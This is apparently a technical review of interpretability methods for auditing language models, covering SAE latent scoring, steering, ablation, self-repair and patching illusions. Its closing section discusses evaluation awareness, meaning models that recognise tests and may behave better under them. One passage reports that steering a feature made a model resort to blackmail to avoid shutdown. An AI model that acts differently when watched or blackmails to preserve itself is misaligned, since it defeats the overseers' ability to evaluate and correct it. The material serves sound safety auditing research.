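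Most labels describe only the inputs a latent responds to. A language model writes each label from the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and the label's score depends only on how well it predicts where else the latent fires. Neither step uses the latent's decoder direction. Replacing that direction with a random one would leave the label and score unchanged but change the effect of steering with the latent. The label also omits the sign of any effect, so a latent that fires during a harmful act could be suppressing that act.

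These labels are still somewhat useful as a guide to steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well labels predicted each SAE's activity and how well its latents steered the model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest. But the study compared whole SAEs, so its result doesn't help anyone choose a latent within one.

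### Scoring the two roles

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent one score for responding to an input and another for driving an output. Both scores start from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to the latent's direction. The 20 tokens with the highest resulting logits are those the latent would promote if later layers didn't change its effect.

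For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and find the token with the strongest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are among the latent's 20

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and greatly increase the latent's activation. They then find the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens:

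output score = change in (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*

The rank has little effect on the output score here. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.996. The score is therefore close to the probability gained by whichever of the latent's tokens does best.

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| | Latent 9508, layer 8 | Latent 8827, layer 22 |
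| --- | --- | --- |
| Top tokens | Variants of "primary" | Variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text after steering "She saw a" | No mention of "primary", then "school school school" at high strength | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |

The first latent does affect the output when steering is strong enough. The model then writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering has changed which word the later layers process, and "school" often follows that word.

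Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Very few latents scored high on both.

Latents that score high on both are rare partly because of how the scores are defined. Such a latent has to fire on the same words it promotes, but text seldom repeats a word immediately. A latent that fired on angry passages and promoted insults would have an input score near zero, even though it responds to the text. A low input score shows only that the words a latent fires on differ from its top tokens.

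The exceptions mostly promote words that tend to follow the ones they fire on. Latent 6820 in layer 18 fires on "contact" and has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it produces "lenses". Another fires on "long" and produces "term".

### Choosing latents by output score

To test whether the output score predicts how well a latent steers, Arad and colleagues used each latent to steer continuations of 50 opening phrases and counted how many of the latent's 20 tokens appeared in the first 20 tokens of each continuation. The average count per text was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Layer depth doesn't fully explain the gain, because the average among late-layer latents alone still rose from about 0.8 to the same range of 1.1 to 1.4.

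This close relationship is between two similar measurements, which both come from steering the same latent and checking for the same 20 tokens. The output score uses a small intervention to predict the effect of a larger one, so it isn't a structural measure. It is useful mainly because it takes only about six seconds per latent to compute.

A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text contains a concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Scores run from 0 to 2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

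| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE latents, as AxBench published them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the improvement was smaller, at 1.9 times for layer 20 and 1.2 times for layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with particular latents, so discarding a latent can remove a concept from the average without improving how well the model is steered towards it. The gain therefore shows that the filtering score can identify latents that won't work, which is what an auditor needs for a shortlist. Arad and colleagues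 studied only Gemma-2 models and steered with one latent at a time.

Wang and colleagues chose latents from their own dictionaries by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, whichever tokens those were. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than when they chose latents by output score. Some of this gain may come from the procedure, since they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best. Among latents chosen by confidence change, the correlation between label quality and steering was about zero.

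### What reads a feature

A feature can affect the output only through the parts of the network that use it, and activation frequency gives no information about those parts. Two features that fire on exactly the same tokens have the same activation frequency, even if the network uses one to predict the next token and doesn't use the other at all.

An auditor can get some of the missing information from the weights. If one feature writes direction *d* into the residual stream and a later feature's activation depends on the stream through weights *w*, the direct connection between them is

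virtual weight = *w* · *d*

Large virtual weights can be meaningless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its measured influence on the model's predictions is about a thousandth that of the most influential weights from "IN". The paper attributes such weights to superposition. The model has to pass a huge number of connections through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so unrelated parts end up connected. Removing the 70% of connections with the least influence on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats.

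A measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) reduces the problem by accounting for which features fire together. It multiplies the virtual weight between two features by the first feature's average activation, counting tokens more heavily when the second feature fires strongly on them. Suppose feature A has a virtual weight of 3 to feature B and 0.5 to feature C. If A is never active when B is, the connection from A to B has a TWERA of 0. If A's activation averages 4 when C is active, the connection from A to C has a TWERA of 2.

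*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) uses TWERA to distinguish features that look alike. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* describes as a dictionary trained to imitate a model's blocks of neurons.

When a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?", two features fire on the word "green". Both have green-related top tokens and similar activating examples. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The first connects most strongly downstream to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the second connects most strongly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes.

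This suggested that the inert feature would matter on a different prompt. When the team asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is better evidence than a plausible reading of the connections.

A broader test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5.

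| Information about each feature | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, these scores would move the right feature's average position from 2.4 to 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing, so the downstream connections helped only slightly. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the note gives no margins of error. The team chose groups that the usual descriptions couldn't easily separate, which may make those descriptions look worse than they are in general. The note doesn't name the model behind the ten groups, and the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

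Goel and colleagues also give an auditing example, in which the goal was to find which features could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but steering with the others did not.

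TWERA is evidence that a structural measure can predict an effect if it accounts for the downstream components that read the feature. Gradient attribution also accounts for them, but only for one prompt at a time. Like frequency, though, TWERA depends on the corpus. If two features fire together only when a model is deceiving someone, and the corpus contains no deception, TWERA gives their connection a weight of zero.

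### One latent, different effects

A latent known to drive the output may still have different effects on different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examined this in Gemma-2-2B by comparing value-like latents, which are tied to fixed information (such as which country a city is in), with pointer-like latents, which are tied to an operation (such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt).

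To find pointer-like latents, the researchers looked for ones that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of a task's examples. Ablating these sets caused the drops in accuracy of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points described earlier. The model had answered every example correctly before ablation, and each control figure is an average over 20 random sets matched for frequency and strength. Four of the twelve combinations of task and SAE type show how much the results varied:

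| Task | SAE type | Latents ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Accuracy after ablating controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy from a repeated sequence | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Match trigger words to a label | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented words | ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| Apply a rule about invented words | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

On the invented-word task, ablating 20 latents from one dictionary did far more damage than ablating 78 from another. The apparent importance of a set of latents therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The frequency matching may also be looser than it sounds, because the selection rule probably took most of the latents that fire this often on a task, leaving few equally frequent ones to use as controls. This concern would not apply if the researchers measured frequency on other text.

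They then ablated latents one at a time, in up to 64 contexts each, and recorded the change in every logit. To compare two contexts, they measured the cosine similarity between the logit changes. A similarity of 1 means the ablation shifted the logits in the same direction both times.

Suppose a latent helps the model copy words. Ablating it lowers the logit of "apple" on one prompt and the logit of "car" on another. If no other logits change, the similarity between the two effects is 0, even though the latent helped copy a word both times.

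Consistent effects were rare. Of 239 pointer-like latents, only three pushed the output in one consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the study's categories. Among 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, 25 had effects in one consistent direction, and about 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions.

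This exposes a gap in the output score, which is based on a fixed list of tokens and a single neutral prompt. A latent that copies words would probably score near zero, however much the model relied on it. However, the study covers only layer 12 of the model's 26, close to the middle layers where Arad and colleagues found both scores were low. Latents in the last layers often promote particular words, so their effects may well be more consistent.

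### Where the two roles overlap

Other models also have early latents that respond to words and late latents that promote them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured both roles from the weights alone, by comparing each latent's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings and its decoder direction with the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents that matched a coherent group of input words were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. The share of latents that matched a coherent group of output words rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

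In the Gemma-2 models, both measures were high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. These models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so an early latent that responds to "primary" can also appear to promote "primary" when judged by its weights. Arad and colleagues could distinguish the two roles by intervening on the latents.

Liu and Deng also found latents that mainly affect attention, by changing what a token's position attends to or how much attention it attracts. They ablated these latents and compared the change in the relevant attention with the change from ablating control latents at the same position. The typical ratio was between 43 and 2,161 for latents that change what the position attends to, and between 9 and 37 for latents that change how much attention it attracts. The controls had directions of similar length,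 but the prompts were the ones that activated the tested latents most, so the controls were probably firing more weakly, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a latent of this kind could be important to the computation despite low input and output scores.

A feature can also play both roles. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, latents that respond to particular words tended to have stronger connections to the next layer's attention than other latents did, so they also seem to help direct what the model computes next.

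Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that responding to a property and driving it are related, because latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the property tend to be effective for steering. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not steer with the latents one at a time. They compared each latent's similarity to the probe with its rank on statistics such as how differently it fires on positive and negative reviews. Their own experiments show that rank does not reliably predict how well latents steer. When they replaced half of the top 100 latents with random lower-ranked ones, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

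Steering along the probe's own direction is a more direct test, and its results varied by model. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the success rate by 9 to 27 percentage points on three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and getting the model to answer from the prompt rather than from its memory. In Gemma-2-2B, it added 6 points on the first task and only about 1 on each of the others. So steering along a direction that reveals a property sometimes changes that property, but an auditor would have to check each case.

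Liu and colleagues had more success with similarity between latents. Adding latents that resembled the highest-ranked ones beat adding random candidates by 2 to 6 points under all four ranking methods they tried. When a dictionary has split a concept across several latents, this method can recover the ones that rank low because they fire less.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that a latent's similarity to other latents also predicts how strongly it must be steered. For each latent, they found the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, then compared it with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents with more similar neighbours tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B,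 there was no correlation among the latents that reached the ten-point threshold.

A likely reason is that steering along one latent's direction also pushes along similar directions. If a neighbouring latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the chosen one, a push of 10 along the chosen direction is also a push of 4 along the neighbour's. When the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. The measure needs only the dictionary's weights, so an auditor could compute it before running the model.

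The same experiment shows that steering with a latent can produce effects the latent doesn't normally have. Of the 75 latents tested at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 59 never fired on a set of 99 safety-related prompts, so they can't have contributed to refusals on those prompts. Yet 73 of the 75 produced the required increase in refusals when used for steering. An auditor who relied on steering alone would have listed nearly all 59 inactive latents as causes of refusal. Khan and colleagues didn't steer with random directions for comparison, so some of the increase may be what any strong steering would cause.

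## When ablation and patching themselves mislead

Researchers judge structural measures by comparing them with interventions, so errors in the interventions matter too. Like steering, ablation and patching can produce effects that a component doesn't normally have, and they can also miss effects that it does have.

### Two copies of one signal

The simplest way to miss an effect is for the network to hold the same information twice. Suppose components *a* and *b* each equal 1 when a prompt mentions France, and the network computes

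output = *a* + *b* − *ab*

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 1. Removing *a* leaves 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and removing *b* also leaves 1, but removing both leaves 0. As in the earlier circuit that needed either A or B, ablating one component at a time shows no effect.

Gradient attribution fails here too. The gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which is zero when *b* is 1. A component that never affects the output would also have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so these tests can't distinguish it from *a* or *b*.

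Removing one of two copies has no effect on the output only when the other copy is already sufficient. If the output were just *a* + *b*, removing either copy would halve it.

### Self-repair

In this example, *b* stays the same when *a* disappears, but in language models, later components often change after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Because of this self-repair, ablation can underestimate the effect a component had.

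A well-documented case occurs in GPT-2 when the model has to name the person who receives a gift. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

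McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. After they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late blocks of neurons that normally push down the model's top answer also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

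Self-repair must have some cause besides dropout, because this model's developers trained it without dropout. An earlier explanation was that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, might encourage a network to develop backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures the repair of a single head by comparing its direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token, with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

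They found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, but it was partial and very uneven. The same head could be barely repaired on one token and more than fully repaired on another, so that ablating it improved the prediction. They are still fairly optimistic about finding important components, because a few matter far more than the rest and would stand out even if repair hid part of their effect. Components near the cut-off are easier to misjudge.

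### What causes the repair

Some of the repair comes from the same rescaling of the final vector that lets nullspace latents change a model's confidence. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shortens the vector by about 2%. Dividing by the smaller length raises the remaining 9.5 to about 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

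Another part comes from components that were already offsetting the head's output before the ablation. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This drop correctly measures what the output loses without the early component, but it understates how much that component writes.

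Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing relationship explains self-repair in general. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their activations by graded amounts and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

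contribution = *c* + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the neurons have their normal activations, 0 when they carry no information about which verdict is right, and −1 when they have the activations of the opposite statement. A component with a negative γ counteracts the neurons' signal, and this effect shrinks as the signal weakens.

Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. The components therefore responded in proportion to the signal, with no sign that they detected a fault and switched on.

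The test covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the 52 out of 81 result doesn't show how common opposition is in general. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task.

Gong and colleagues describe GPT-2's backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail, and a component with a standing response can also fit that description. If *c* = 1 and γ = −1, its contribution is 0 in the intact model and rises to 1 when the signal is gone, even though it follows the same rule throughout. A single ablation can't distinguish it from a component that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold.

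A model can also have more than one repair mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text in Pythia-410M, a small language model. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that had suppressed the copied answer lost almost all of their effect. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so the response must depend on other routes through the model.

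Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating every remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2, a documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, worse than chance. The method is therefore specific to the heads removed, but the auditor must already know which heads to remove.

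### Switching on an idle pathway

Patching can make the opposite mistake and show an effect along a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. It has an input *x* and three hidden units, and with simple weights it looks like this:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

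The unit *h*₁ tracks the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The unit *h*₂ could change the output, but it is always zero. All the information that reaches the output goes through *h*₃.

Now we run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in part of its state from *x* = 3. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), so they differ by (2, 0, 2). We patch only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The part of the difference along that direction is (1, 1, 0), which gives a patched state of (2, 1, 1) and an output of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

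That is exactly the output for *x* = 3, but the patch produced it by using the variation in *h*₁ to turn on *h*₂, which never happens when the network runs normally. The matching output can therefore wrongly suggest that the patch located where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues suggest repeating the patch without the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Here that leaves only *h*₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. They also suggest checking how much the activations normally vary along the remaining part.

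Makelov and colleagues also reported a case in a language model. Patching one direction within a layer of neurons scored 46.7% on a measure of how far the answer moved, while patching the whole layer scored −8%. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that sensible explanations can also meet the paper's definition of an illusion, and that the cases seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

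*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) supports the concern about training. It proves that when a state is split into perpendicular parts and the changes are small, the effects of patching each part separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other parts together shift the output in the opposite direction.

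The rule is exact in the tiny network because the network is linear. Patching the whole state changes the output by 2. Patching along *h*₃ and the misleading direction together changes it by 4, and patching along the one remaining perpendicular direction changes it by −2.

Researchers often find directions by training them to have a large effect when patched, which tends to select directions like these. In one small model that judged film reviews, patching a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect at the last state before the output.

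An auditor can check for the problem by patching the whole state at the same place, since that involves no training. If patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole state, that is a warning sign, but a match doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. In the tiny network, patching the misleading direction and patching the whole state both change the output by 2.

### What to put in a component's place

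Ablation also needs a replacement value. The common choices are zero, the component's average, and its activation on a contrasting input, which is called counterfactual ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and both are equally common:

| Replacement | Change on true statements | Change on false statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 5 to 0 | 3 to 0 |
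| Average | 5 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Counterfactual | 5 to 3 | 3 to 5 |

Mean ablation removes the difference in the neuron's value between true and false statements, and counterfactual ablation reverses it. On a true statement, zero ablation moves the neuron towards "false" 2.5 times as far as counterfactual ablation does. On a false statement, it pushes the neuron even further from its value for true statements, so it could make the model more confident that the statement is false.

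Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero, average and randomly drawn replacements each correspond to some value on their λ scale, but that this value differs from prompt to prompt and the researcher doesn't choose it.

Zeroing a component can also put the model in a state it never otherwise enters. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where the head's output could affect only the final rescaling before the logits were computed. The correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been adding to it. They recommend either holding the scaling factor fixed or avoiding zero-ablation.

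Zero is a more natural value for an SAE latent, since latents are off on most tokens. But switching off one latent while leaving on the latents that are usually active with it can still create an unusual combination of activations.

The choice of replacement value can change which components appear to matter in an ablation. In one small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing an attention head's output cut the activation of a latent for repeated words by 57%, but replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%. The head therefore appears to drive the latent under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

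I don't think the mean-ablation result settles the matter. The average came from the same kind of prompts, all of which contained repeated words. If the head did the same thing on every repetition, the average would preserve its contribution, and mean-ablation would show no effect even if the model relied on the head.

Larger studies have found broad agreement between zero-ablation and mean-ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed the components that gradient-based methods had selected for six tasks in five models. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean-ablation.

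In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual ablation on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Ablating neurons selected for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. They got similar results with mean-ablation and zero-ablation.

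These studies ablated sets of components and averaged over many examples, so differences between the methods on individual components could have cancelled out. They are good evidence that the choice of method seldom matters for broad conclusions about large sets, but they don't show that the methods would rank single heads or latents in the same order.

### Where to measure

Researchers usually measure the effect of ablating a latent at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the dictionary. In a dictionary trained slightly differently, the same latent may fire most strongly at another token, and researchers comparing the two dictionaries would then be comparing effects at different tokens.

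To measure the problem, Noël trained six dictionaries for each of two small Gemma models. The six started from the same random weights, so that each latent could be compared across them, but differed in choices such as the learning rate. Between two dictionaries, only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B had the same top token. For Gemma-2-2B, choosing at random from the tokens where each latent fires would have given 3.5% agreement.

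Noël then calculated how much of the variance in measured effects looked like disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents. The two columns of results cover the same latents:

| Model | Each dictionary at its own top tokens | All dictionaries at the same tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens. At 0.0%, any remaining disagreement was too small to detect. With a different rule for choosing the shared tokens, the figure for Gemma-3-1B was 6.3%, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the rule. The comparison also leaves out latents that had no suitable tokens in common.

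Using more text lowered agreement between the dictionaries, because each latent's top token then came from a larger pool of tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement on the top token fell from 18.1% to 10.0% with sixteen times as much text. The problem extends beyond Noël's own dictionaries. Among six that Google released for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, pairs had the same top token for 30 to 48% of matched latents.

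The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in effects in an earlier run on less text, in which each dictionary used its own top tokens. Noël concluded from that run that causal importance isn't a property of a latent, but withdrew the claim after comparing dictionaries on the same tokens. The effect still varies a lot between tokens, and nobody has explained why.

Noël recommends that anyone who publishes an ablation effect should:

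- state which tokens they used and how many they used per latent;
- divide the effect by the size of the edit, which reversed the comparison between rare latents and random directions;
- exclude special tokens such as the marker at the start of a text, which can lower a dictionary's measured variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5;
- give the range of results across reasonable ways of training the dictionary.

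An auditor explaining one particular output can choose the token more easily, because only the firings before that output are relevant. To make a general claim about a latent, the auditor should sample several firings and report how much the effect varies.

### An effect on which output?

The measured effect of an ablation can depend on the readout. In Noël's experiments, ablating a latent changed the model's top token in only 1.7% to 11% of cases, depending on the dictionary, so a test that counted only these changes would usually have shown no effect. In 46% of measurements, the ablation made the original top token more likely. Averaging the signed changes could therefore make a latent with large effects look unimportant, because increases and decreases can cancel out.

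A latent can also affect the output at tokens after the one where it fires. For latents in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the typical KL divergence three tokens later was 38% as large as at the original token. In layer 24, it was 2% as large. Measuring the output only at the original token therefore misses more of the effect for latents in early layers than for those in late layers.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes suppressing a single French latent in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, held up. If the researchers had tested only the model's writing, they might have concluded that they had removed its knowledge of French.

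The paper infers that understanding French and producing it rely on separate mechanisms. I think the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the model can understand French without this latent. The latent might normally help with comprehension, and other latents might make up for it when it is removed.

Ablating components selected for one task may damage every task. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's selected heads and blocks usually did more damage than ablating random ones. But with one of their two selection methods, ablating them lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the components selected for other tasks. Comparing only with random components wouldn't reveal this. An auditor who claims that a component is specific to one behaviour should also ablate the components selected for other behaviours and compare the damage.

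### What a null result supports

Suppose an auditor ablates a latent on 200 prompts and the model's answer never changes. If the prompts are a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that this ablation would change fewer than about 1.5% of answers on similar prompts. The result also shows that the model didn't need the latent to give those 200 answers.

It doesn't show that the latent played no part in them. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be more likely than others to withstand ablation, so a small effect is weak evidence of unimportance. Several other explanations are possible, and an auditor can test for most of them:

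| Possible reason for the null result | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The latent barely fired | Report the size of the edit |
| Another component carries the same signal | Ablate other components again with the latent already removed |
| Later components made up for the loss | Hold their outputs fixed during the ablation |
| The replacement value kept the signal | Use a counterfactual value |
| The information remains in other directions | Train a new probe on the edited activations |
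| The readout missed the change | Measure the whole output distribution, including at later tokens |

Holding later components fixed removes both any repair they would make and the latent's ordinary effects through them, so this test measures only the latent's direct effect. An auditor should report it alongside the normal ablation.

Auditors can also check a null result by ablating something they already know affects the behaviour, using the same prompts and readout. If that has no visible effect either, the test isn't sensitive enough for the null result to mean much.

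No ablation of latents can test information that the dictionary failed to capture. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) therefore reports how closely the dictionary reproduces each activation:

fidelity = 1 − (length of the error) / (length of the activation)

If the error is 30% as long as the activation, fidelity is 0.7. The squared error is only 9% of the activation's squared length, so a score based on squares would make the same dictionary look much more complete. The missing part could affect the behaviour far more or far less than its length suggests, so the layer may still play a part in the behaviour even if ablating every latent in the dictionary has no effect.

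## Auditing a model's awareness that it is being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Many models can tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model brought up testing so often.

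A drop in how often models mention being tested can mislead auditors. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to examine a model's internals. Asking the model isn't enough either, because its answer doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test before the question.

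An auditor needs to establish separately whether a probe can decode the model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model says it is being tested, and whether the recognition changes what the model does. Decoding can be enough to detect the recognition, but explaining the model's behaviour requires evidence that the recognition changes it. To clear the model, the auditor would have to show that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test.

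### What probes find in open models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 37 open-weight models whether chat transcripts came from a test or from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

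Much of this ability came from recognising the format. On a set of prompts that presented each kind of context in both benchmark-style and casual wording, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it tended to call anything in benchmark format a test.

Across 35 models, the best probe reached 0.860, and in nearly every model the probe scored higher than the model's own answers, although the two scores came from different sets of prompts. Another probe, trained on one set of questions, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of them. The same rewording cut Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%.

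Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewording damages the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact. The probe's success shows that some difference between the two groups of questions survives rewording. That difference could be the questions' topic, since the labels record where each question belongs in the dataset, not whether the model recognised a test. The result is therefore better evidence that the probe detects test-like prompts than that it detects the model's recognition of a test.

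### Steering at one layer and at several

To find out whether the signal affects the output, Nayan and colleagues added a direction for evaluation to the activations. At a single layer, this changed AUROC by at most 0.017 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers together had clear effects on three tasks, and random directions of matched size did not reproduce them:

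- its AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones fell by up to 0.123;
- it labelled every real-use prompt in another dataset as a test;
- the share of harmful requests that succeeded moved by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests out of 200.

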